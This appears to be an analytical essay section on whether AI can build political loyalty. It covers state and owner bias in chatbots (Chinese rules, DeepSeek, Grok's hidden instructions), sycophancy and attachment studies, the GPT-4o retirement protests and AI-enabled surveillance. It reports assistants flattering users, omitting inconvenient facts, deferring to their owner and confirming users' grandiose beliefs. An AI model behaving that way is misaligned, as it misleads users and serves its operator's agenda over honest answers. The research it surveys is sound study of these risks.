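Traoré was still in office in November 2026, when The Rio Times' *Sahel Ministers Review Year Two Roadmap* (2026) described him as president of the confederation of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. Thousands had gathered in the capital on 30 September to celebrate his four years in power. His support seems to have survived bad times, but many people may not know how bad the times are. The junta has expelled foreign reporters, and AFP reports that anyone who shares or comments on jihadists' claims of attacks risks one to five years in prison for glorifying terrorism. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish the effect of censorship, which hides failures, from the effect of AI content that invents successes.

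Researchers could separate them in principle. They could compare districts that got fast mobile internet early with similar districts that got it late, as others did with radio signals in Germany and Rwanda. They could also show some Burkinabè the songs and others a real speech, then run a list experiment with placebo names several weeks later. Neither study seems to exist, and the government probably wouldn't welcome one. AI has clearly helped make Traoré famous abroad, but its effect on loyalty at home could be anywhere from zero to large.

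### How an owner or state can tilt an assistant

People have to come across a song about Traoré and choose to watch it, but an AI assistant already has the user's attention, and the user has usually asked it a question. The assistant's owner, or a state with power over the owner, can bias its answers in favour of a leader at four points.

| Point | What changes | How outsiders might find out |
|---|---|---|
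| Training data | The text from which the model first learns contains more praise and less criticism | Ask the same question in several languages; search public datasets |
| Post-training | Developers reward answers that favour the leader | Compare answers about him with answers about similar leaders |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the user doesn't see tells the model before each conversation how to behave | Users coax the model into repeating it, or the company publishes it |
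| Filtering | A separate program blocks questions, removes answers or limits which web pages the model can search | Answers vanish or refusals follow a pattern |

Hidden instructions are the quickest to change, since an employee can rewrite them in minutes, but also the easiest to expose. Bias from the training data is slow to create and may be unintentional, but it is harder to expose because there is no single sentence for a journalist to find.

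### Political rules for chatbots in China

China openly makes political acceptability a condition of offering a chatbot to the public. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should exclude a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political offences. They should also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers should be acceptable.

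The standard also tests refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5% of those on another list, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. A developer therefore can't comply simply by making the assistant avoid politics, because the assistant has to be able to discuss the political system in an acceptable way.

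Users have sometimes seen the filter working. In January 2025, people who asked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek about subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square reported that it began to write an answer, then deleted it and suggested another topic. DeepSeek had released its model for anyone to download, and the American company Perplexity soon published a version post-trained to answer such questions. A bias introduced in post-training can thus be reversed, but only by someone with a copy of the model, so people using the official app in China could not do this.

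The product that comes closest to an AI personality cult is a chatbot trained partly on "Xi Jinping Thought", the official name for the Chinese leader's political philosophy. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2024 that a research institute under China's internet regulator had built it. Xi's philosophy was one of seven collections of text used for the chatbot, and most of the others dealt with information technology. The institute was using the chatbot internally and had not released it to the public. The project may have done more to show the institute's loyalty to Xi than to make other people loyal to him.

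This evidence shows that a state can make developers filter and shape political answers nationwide, but not that those answers make people loyal. Chinese users already read censored news and studied approved textbooks, so the assistant mostly repeats what they have read before. Its main effect may be to keep a new source of information from contradicting the old ones.

### When state media enter the training data

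A government can also influence assistants that it neither owns nor regulates. Hannah Waight and colleagues tested this in *State media control influences large language models*. They first compared countries by asking models about each country's government in a language spoken there. The answers were more favourable in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This correlation doesn't establish that media control is the cause, because people in those countries may write differently about politics for other reasons.

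The researchers therefore looked for the mechanism in China. They found text that the state had scripted or coordinated in public datasets used to train models. When they trained a freely available model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers in this way. They also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and the Chinese answers were more favourable.

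State media could influence American AI models without any official contacting the companies, because they publish a great deal, charge nothing and let other outlets copy them, while many independent newspapers are behind paywalls or have closed. Someone who asks a foreign assistant a question in Chinese, expecting an outside view, may get a milder version of the official one. The study measured what the models wrote, but not whether it made readers fonder of the government.

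### How people noticed Grok's tilt

The Grok episodes of 2025 show the same problem inside a private company in a country with a free press. In February, users found a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions.

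In July, when people asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant to its own. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the model's instructions. If this explanation is right, an AI assistant can come to defer to its owner without being instructed to.

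In November, Grok told users that Musk was among the greatest minds in history and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, and many of the replies disappeared. People joked about him for days because of the flattery, and there is no sign that it won him any followers.

Outsiders caught each of these biases for reasons that might not apply elsewhere. Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people could compare them. Users could extract its instructions and, in July, watch the searches it ran. The answers were also blatant, and journalists were free to mock them. We know only about the biases that someone noticed, so we can't tell from these cases how many subtler ones remain undetected in Grok or any other assistant.

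### Open praise and quiet omission

A singer kneeling before a captain is obviously propaganda, even to people who enjoy it. Open praise can also backfire. Chinese readers of Huang's poem about Xi rated their government lower afterwards. Omission gives people much less to object to. Suppose someone asks an assistant why bread has become expensive. It accurately mentions a drought and the world price of wheat but leaves out that the president's brother controls the import licences. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, and the user could detect the bias only if they already knew about the brother.

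Some experimental evidence suggests that people miss this kind of slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and later survey answers moved towards that side, and many did not notice the slant. The subject was not a leader, though, and few people feel as strongly about social media as they do about a president.

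Omitting information probably protects existing support better than it creates new support. An assistant that never mentions the brother gives nobody a reason to love the president, but it could keep a disappointed supporter from blaming him when bread runs short.

### Would users switch?

Where several assistants compete, it is seriously harder for a company to use its own to promote a leader, because people may abandon an assistant they know to be biased, or at least stop believing it. In a divided country, a company that tilted its product towards a politician would offend about half its customers, and rivals would probably publish comparisons that showed the bias. Anyone who disliked what Grok said about Musk could switch to another assistant within a minute.

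Distrusting an assistant protects people less than switching to another one. Participants in the American election experiments knew that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and it still persuaded them a little. Someone who distrusts an assistant on politics may also keep using it for tax forms and homework, and it will still summarise the news when they ask.

Switching assistants protects people only if they notice the bias, can reach an alternative without the same bias, and can leave without losing too much. People in China largely lack access to such an alternative, because the government blocks the main foreign assistants and licenses the domestic ones. Some people get round the block, but they were probably sceptical already. Leaving is becoming harder everywhere as assistants store more of a person's files, habits and past conversations. An employer or a school may also choose the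 assistant, leaving the user no say.

The last condition could fail even in a country with no AI industry or national chatbot. If Burkina Faso's journalists are in exile, in the army or afraid to write, state media and Traoré's admirers produce most of the new text about the country, including reports of electric cars and mobile clinics that don't exist. Foreign assistants will learn from that text and search it for answers. If the pattern that Waight and colleagues found holds there, a Burkinabè who switched from one assistant to another could get much the same account of Traoré from both.

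## Whether people can become loyal to an AI system

Traoré's admirers all admire the same man, but someone who loves a chatbot usually does so alone, in conversations that nobody else sees. Proof that people grow fond of AI systems would therefore not establish mass loyalty unless their separate attachments also formed a shared allegiance to the system or to whoever runs it.

### How attachment could form

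Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody and starts asking an AI assistant about bus routes and recipes. It answers at three in the morning, at little or no cost, which makes it easier to reach than most friends or professionals, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out. It stores her sister's name and brings it up weeks later. It tells her that she handled a row at work well. She starts to confide in it, which makes its advice fit her better, so she asks for more. After some months she consults it before she talks to other people, and later instead of them. By then, few people still know enough about her life to tell her when its advice is bad.

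Each step makes the next more likely, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

There is good evidence that AI systems agree with and flatter their users, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

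The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half used a version that took their side, and half used one that did not. People who used the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, a drop of 10%. In the other experiment, where people read a single AI reply about an invented dispute, the drop was 28%.

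Participants in both experiments rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. They stated this willingness right after one encounter, so it doesn't show that anyone came back.

### A month of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. Participants talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. The researchers also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or British politics, and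 whether the model had access to their earlier conversations.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not decline with engagement, as people who used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Although they felt less understood as the weeks went by, they ended the trial more interested in having an AI companion in future than people who had used the cold versions.

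Unlike Weber's followers, these participants grew more attached to something they enjoyed less, which looks more like dependence than devotion.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They measured each person's wanting only four times, once a week, so some people probably fell into that group by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When people also discussed personal matters, about one more person showed it for every 11.

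Participants could easily tell whether the model remembered them, but this had almost no effect on how attached they became. The story of the woman in the new city suggests a much larger effect. The topic of conversation mattered more. Participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, and the gap widened during the month. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises an earlier four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which found that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more drawn to it, became more dependent on it.

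At the end of the British trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. This was a real but tiny sacrifice, and on average participants still saw the AI as more like a tool than a friend. The trial used a fairly small model and lasted a month, so it didn't measure how people feel about a companion they have had for years. But it tested ordinary adults rather than people who had sought out a companion, and its results give little reason to expect most ordinary adults to become devoted to an AI.

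### Dependence in real conversations

The largest non-experimental study comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. They called this disempowerment potential. They also looked for conditions that might make it worse, such as emotional attachment.

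| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Leaving moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Leaving personal decisions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Emotional attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on the AI to function | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
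| Treating the AI as a superior authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe attachment means something like telling Claude "I don't know who I am without you", and severe reliance means being unable to get through the day without it.

These are shares of conversations, not of people. If everyone had ten conversations that week, a rate of 1 in 1,200 could mean that one person in 1,200 showed severe attachment in all ten, or that one person in 120 showed it in one. The rates may be higher for other products, because about 40% of Claude conversations involved software development, where such patterns are very rare. At least 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

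Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when a user seemed to have acted on the AI's words and regretted it, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a conversation did no harm, and an operator that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally increase dependence.

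Between late 2024 and late 2025, these patterns became more common in rated conversations. Anthropic can't say why, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. It also says that Claude rarely pushed people in a direction of its own; users asked what to do or whether they were right, and Claude complied.

### The protest over GPT-4o

The clearest case of many people defending an AI system together began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and many people liked its warm manner. During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

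After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Attachment may have been more prominent in Japan. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) analysed a small sample of posts and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

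In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust". A petition reached roughly 21,900 signatures, according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model themselves.

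This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier complaints had led it to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and to let users adjust their warmth. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share was probably higher among people who could choose the model, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so didn't have the option. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement and then gradually fell.

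*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counted 61,846 original posts under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o. They came from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so fewer than one in 100,000 of them posted under the hashtag. Many attached users surely never posted, so we can't use this count to estimate how common attachment was. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. These shares are approximate because Wu used another OpenAI model to sort the posts.

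Some protesters were loyal in the sense used here, because they spent months campaigning although nobody paid or ordered them to. But their loyalty was to GPT-4o, and it set them against OpenAI, the company that ran it. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." OpenAI could not transfer that affection to GPT-5 by putting the new model in the same chat window.

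People's attachment to the model still gave it some protection against being retired. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that training a model to be emotionally responsive can lead people to oppose its retirement. Even if nobody planned it, this opposition could make a flawed system harder to withdraw.

### Groups that treat AI as sacred

*AI Worship as a New Form of Religion* (McArthur, 2023) predicted that chatbots would soon inspire religions devoted to AI. An earlier attempt to start one had made little progress. The former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future in 2017 to worship a superintelligent AI, and filed paperwork to register it as a church, as Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Levandowski relaunched it in 2023, but according to an article from the University of Groningen,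 it seems to have struggled to get started.

Robotheism is a newer movement centered on chatbots. According to *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in The Link, its followers believe they have awakened a god inside their AI, and they call themselves "spark bearers", a title the chatbot gave them. The piece describes the movement as growing but doesn't say how many followers it has, and the volume of AI-written posts does not indicate its size.

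Out of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues examined about 540 in which the user seemed to treat it as a superior authority to a moderate or severe degree. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, and a divine or spiritual role was among the less common ones. This suggests that private worship of AI is rare, although people who worship AI might prefer other chatbots.

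Many more people use AI within existing religions. *From churches to chatbots* (Richter, 2026) describes a Californian pastor who built a chatbot from his own sermons and a Swiss chapel that put an AI Jesus in its confessional. An AI Jesus's authority comes from Jesus, and a believer who talks to it may become more committed to Christianity rather than to the AI. Counting the users of religious chatbots would therefore greatly overstate the number of people who worship AI.

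The religion scholar Shipley (2026) argues in *The Guru in Your Pocket* that AI can acquire something like Weber's charismatic authority "one person at a time", a new development that he thinks people miss when they look for churches. A chatbot answers at once, adapts to the user's circumstances and sounds authoritative even about questions with no correct answer, such as what someone's suffering means. Over time, the user may come to see it as a uniquely perceptive guide. Shipley cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

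He also acknowledges that AI has no shared creed, congregation or membership, and that most users don't regard it as religious. His comparison explains how one person could come to trust a chatbot deeply, but not how such people would act together, which is what made Weber's leaders powerful.

### Why personal bonds might divide people

Each user bonds with a character that partly reflects that user. One person's companion is a patient grandmother who shares his faith, and another's is a sarcastic atheist. Both companions may run on the same model, but their users have no common doctrine and may never meet.

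Flattery makes the division worse. If a husband and wife each ask the same assistant about their quarrel, it may tell both that they are right. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets, chosen ones or God, and people who each believe this about themselves will have trouble uniting as followers.

Leaving a human group can also mean losing friends, as it would have for converts to the Unification Church, whereas someone who loses interest in private conversations with a chatbot disappoints no one.

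But users may have more in common than this argument assumes. In the Claude study, the vast majority of attachment was to the AI itself rather than to characters that users had invented. The GPT-4o protesters had each lost a friend with a different name, yet they recognised one another's loss and campaigned together in 38 languages. However, they agreed on little besides keeping the model, which is much less than sharing a belief about who should rule.

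### One update, millions of bonds

Someone who wanted to use these attachments politically might not need to organise users into a group, because one update reaches all of them. The grandmother persona and the sarcastic atheist persona could keep their separate voices and both begin to mention, when the subject came up, that the governor was doing his best about the floods. Their users' opinions of the governor could shift in the same direction without the users ever meeting or agreeing on anything else. Personalisation might even help by giving each user a reason they would accept.

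The risk is clearer with religious chatbots, because a user may take an answer as a command from God. Keane and Shapiro warn that anyone who controls a "godbot" could use it for their own ends. They report that on some apps, a chatbot speaking as Krishna has already told users to support India's ruling party. That answer may have come from the training data rather than an operator's instructions, and it doesn't show that any believer obeyed.

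OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows that an operator can alter every user's bond with a model at once, and can even intervene specifically in emotional conversations. It also shows the risk to the operator, since users immediately noticed the change in personality and protested. A political slant might be harder to notice if the personality stayed the same, as with the biased assistants that leave out inconvenient facts. Nobody has tested whether attached users would notice a slant sooner, because they know the character so well, or forgive it more readily.

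The number of attached people also limits an operator's influence. Before the British trial began, 8% of participants said they used AI weekly for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. If 8% of all adults used AI this way, and one operator served them all and moved each by 10 pp, the average shift across all adults would be 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 pp. If half of all adults used AI this way, the average shift would be 5 pp. Attachment might make each person easier to influence, but it could not produce mass loyalty until far more people were attached to systems under the same control.

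### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure whether long use of one assistant makes people's opinions more alike. For example, two users might initially rate a governor at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale. If the assistant mainly flatters them, their ratings might move to 20 and 80 after a year, leaving the average at 50. If the operator is steering them, their ratings might move to 40 and 80, raising the average to 60. A study that reported only how strongly people felt afterwards would miss this difference.

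Another test would show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Participants could spend a month with a warm or a cold version of an AI, as in the British trial, and then hear it argue for a policy they had opposed at the start. If the warm version changed no more minds than the cold one, attachment would add little to what any persuasive chatbot can do. If it changed many more, and the effect lasted after participants stopped using the AI, the danger of a single operator controlling such a system would be much more serious.

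People's choices when loyalty requires giving something up would be even better evidence. OpenAI could count how many of GPT-4o's last daily users cancelled their subscriptions after 13 February 2026 and how many switched to the next model. Those who cancelled gave up a useful service for the sake of the old model, while the others needed ChatGPT more, even if they missed GPT-4o badly.

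## Whether surveillance produces loyalty or only obedience

Surveillance changes behaviour by making it more likely that a ruler will find out what someone did. It could create loyalty only indirectly, for example if people who had acted loyally for years came to believe in what they were doing. A companion chatbot, by contrast, might win its operator some affection by being pleasant to talk to.

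Of the three most careful studies of surveillance, one counted protests, another measured prisoner numbers and public spending, and the third surveyed people's trust in strangers. None measured whether people privately thought better of their ruler.

### Fewer protests

Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and the technology then makes unrest less common. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between county and province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

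Police bought more of the technology where there had already been unrest, so the researchers couldn't just compare later unrest in places with more and less of it. Instead, they used the weather, which affects protests but isn't affected by police software purchases. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether a protest also breaks out in a particular prefecture.

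Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as much effect where they had also bought more cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it is only marginally significant in the simplest version of the analysis.

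Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their measure of unrest also includes public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, but not opinions, so a prefecture where fewer people protest may have just as many angry residents as before.

### More prisoners and less welfare

A ruler who can't identify his serious opponents has a reason to keep everyone fairly content, because satisfied moderates won't join a protest that radicals start. If surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them becomes cheaper than spending money on everyone. Xu (2020) tested this theory in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that different parts of China completed at different times.

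The first phase linked databases of residents to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and the others finished later. In the early group's counties, public security spending then grew 3.6% to 11.6% more than in the others, depending on the statistical method, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the counties had not simply moved money from one budget to the other.

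The second phase added street cameras in three waves of pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. The cameras led to about 0.1 more known political prisoners per county each year, almost doubling the average of 0.13. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the system, but the data can't show which.

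These results describe what local governments did and don't measure residents' opinions of those governments. But they suggest that surveillance could reduce loyalty even if nobody minds the cameras. Pensions and hospitals give people a sincere reason to support a government, and a ruler who can find his opponents has less need to provide these benefits.

### What the Stasi left behind

The best evidence on how surveillance changes people's attitudes comes from East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in a country of around 17 million. Most informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

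The Stasi's district offices decided how to watch their own areas, although the central government made almost every other decision. Two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore have similar economies and the same laws but very different numbers of informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared such pairs, using a survey that had followed East Germans since June 1990. The paper classified people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

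An average county had about 38 active informers for every 10,000 residents. In counties with 14 more per 10,000 (one standard deviation), people trusted strangers about a tenth of a standard deviation less in 2003 and 2008. They were also less interested in politics and 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote, and they earned 84 euros a month less. The counties had not differed in this way in the 1920s and 1930s on measures such as turnout and unemployment, which makes it more likely that the informers caused the later differences.

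A tenth of a standard deviation is a small difference for any one person, but strikingly, it was still measurable almost twenty years after the Stasi had gone. People in the more heavily watched counties took less part in politics, although the researchers had thought surveillance might make people keener to vote, to prevent another dictatorship.

People who distrust strangers are harder to organise, which helps a ruler who fears revolt but doesn't make them fond of him. The survey didn't measure how loyal people had been to the East German government. That government fell in 1989 despite having one of the densest networks of informers in history.

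Cameras may damage trust less than informers did, because an informer could turn out to be a friend. Xu notes that digital surveillance needs fewer human agents and is easier to disguise. An AI companion that passed its users' confidences to the police would be much more like an informer. If people found out, they might stop confiding in it, and perhaps in one another.

### The calibration dilemma

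The Stasi had to decide whom to watch closely, and a government that uses AI to predict who will cause trouble has to make the same decision. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no government can avoid what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A prediction system gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. A lower threshold misses fewer real opponents but catches more innocent people, who then have a reason to resent the government.

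The dilemma is worse when opponents are rare. Suppose a government scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else correctly. It will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand flagged people is a real threat, even though the system is 99% accurate, because that share also depends on the base rate, meaning how common threats are in the whole population.

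Anastasopoulos and Lian also claim that better AI can't solve the problem, because no amount of processing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. But the number of false alarms depends on the error rate as well as the base rate, and better AI can reduce the error rate. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan wrongly flags about 100 people instead of 10,000.

The government can also check the flagged people again before any police officer sees their names. An AI agent could review their messages, contacts and purchases at little cost. If this second check were 99% accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, only about one innocent person would remain on the list.

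| Method | Innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged | Share of the list who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 10,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One check, 99.99% accurate | 100 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 99.99% check, then an unrelated 99% check | 1 | 9.9 | 10 in 11 |
| 99.99% check, then a check that clears only half of the innocent | 50 | 9.9 | 1 in 6 |

The last row is there because two checks often make the same mistakes. If the first system flags a student who reads banned books for a thesis, a second system given the same reading list probably will too. Automated follow-up is most useful when it draws on new information.

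Even 10,000 false alarms per million residents might not overwhelm a determined police state. If an officer needed one day to clear each person, a single scan would occupy about 45 officers for a year, and monthly scans would occupy about 550. The Stasi employed about 5,000 people per million residents. Quiet follow-up would also cause less resentment than arrests, because most people wrongly flagged would never know.

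The harder question is whether any system could predict who will become a threat with 99.99% accuracy. Developers can test facial recognition on photographs of people whose names they already know. They can't test a prediction that someone will become a threat in the same way, because once the police have arrested that person, nobody finds out what they would have done. The system has to learn from people the police suspected in the past, so it may only become very good at predicting whom the police would suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, but doubt that it can pick out unknown opponents from millions of ordinary people.

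Some trade-off remains at any level of accuracy. At 99.99%, a single scan of China's 1.4 billion people would still wrongly flag about 140,000 of them. But a ruler can tolerate such mistakes if they harm the regime less than the opposition the system prevents would, and better AI makes that condition easier to meet.

### People adapt and officials distort

Anastasopoulos and Lian raise two objections that don't depend on rare events. The first is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home and move conversations offline, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras.

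Avoiding surveillance gives opponents some protection, but it also makes opposition harder. An organiser who leaves her phone at home can't easily tell 5,000 people where to meet. If everyone who dislikes the government discusses it only in their kitchens, the surveillance system fails to detect them but still achieves much of what the ruler wanted.

The second objection is that the officials who supply the data may have reasons to distort it. A county chief whose promotion depends on stability has a reason to omit incidents, while one whose superiors demand vigilance has a reason to report threats that don't exist. Companies that sell surveillance systems may also exaggerate how well they work. More powerful software can't recover an incident that nobody recorded, though it may flag a county whose reports look too good.

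A government could also use AI to monitor its own officials. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's idea of a "two-layer panopticon". Zhang notes that information alone doesn't stop a protest, since local police and neighbourhood workers have to act on it, and that governments used to have little idea whether these people were patrolling and reporting. If digital tools make their work visible, some of the distortion should shrink. Officials at the top could still distort what the ruler hears, and they usually run the monitoring.

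### AI that learns from frightened people

Repression also affects the text used to train AI. When people fear punishment, they stop writing what they think, so a censorship model has fewer examples of real criticism to learn from and gets worse at recognising it. The political scientist Eddie Yang called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in an early summary of his research, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reproduces.

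Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which uses an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, found that AI censored less accurately after more repression. The AI's accuracy fell furthest during political crises, when a ruler needs the tool most. In a crisis, people suddenly say what they had been hiding, and the model's training data contains little like it.

More data from the same frightened population did not easily fix the problem, but text from freer countries helped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests that authoritarian governments might train censorship systems on posts from X or Facebook, but cautions that this has limits. Chinese users also keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones.

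In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms and more computing power aren't enough either. That may underestimate how well AI can censor. Today's language models are trained on text from around the world, including much criticism of governments, and can often work out an unfamiliar pun from context. They might therefore need far fewer local examples than the systems in his experiment.

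His argument applies more strongly to loyalty than to censorship. A model can learn to recognise a joke about the president from foreign jokes about presidents, but foreign data can't teach it whether a woman in Chengdu means the praise she posts, because a frightened critic and a sincere admirer may write the same sentence. This is the same preference falsification that misleads pollsters, and people have even more reason to falsify their views when they know a model is scoring their loyalty.

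A ruler could try to tell real loyalty from pretence by watching what people do when they think they are alone. This would work only while people didn't know about it. After the first arrests for something said in a bedroom, people would start pretending to be loyal there too.

### Blank paper in China

China's pandemic controls show how quickly people can stop obeying. The health code on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. A red code sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

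For nearly three years, most people obeyed the codes. In October 2022, someone hung banners attacking the "dictator" from a bridge in Beijing, and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. On 7 December, the government announced the broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It then detained or pressured some protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then abruptly loosens it. The events fit this pattern, but they aren't a clean test of predictive AI. The health code classified people by infection risk, and the lockdowns would have angered people whatever software enforced them. The economy was also under strain, so the protests may not have been the main reason the policy changed.

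The episode shows that the daily scans of hundreds of millions of people had revealed little about support for the policy. Punishing some protesters afterwards was also easier than predicting who would protest, because they had already appeared in public.

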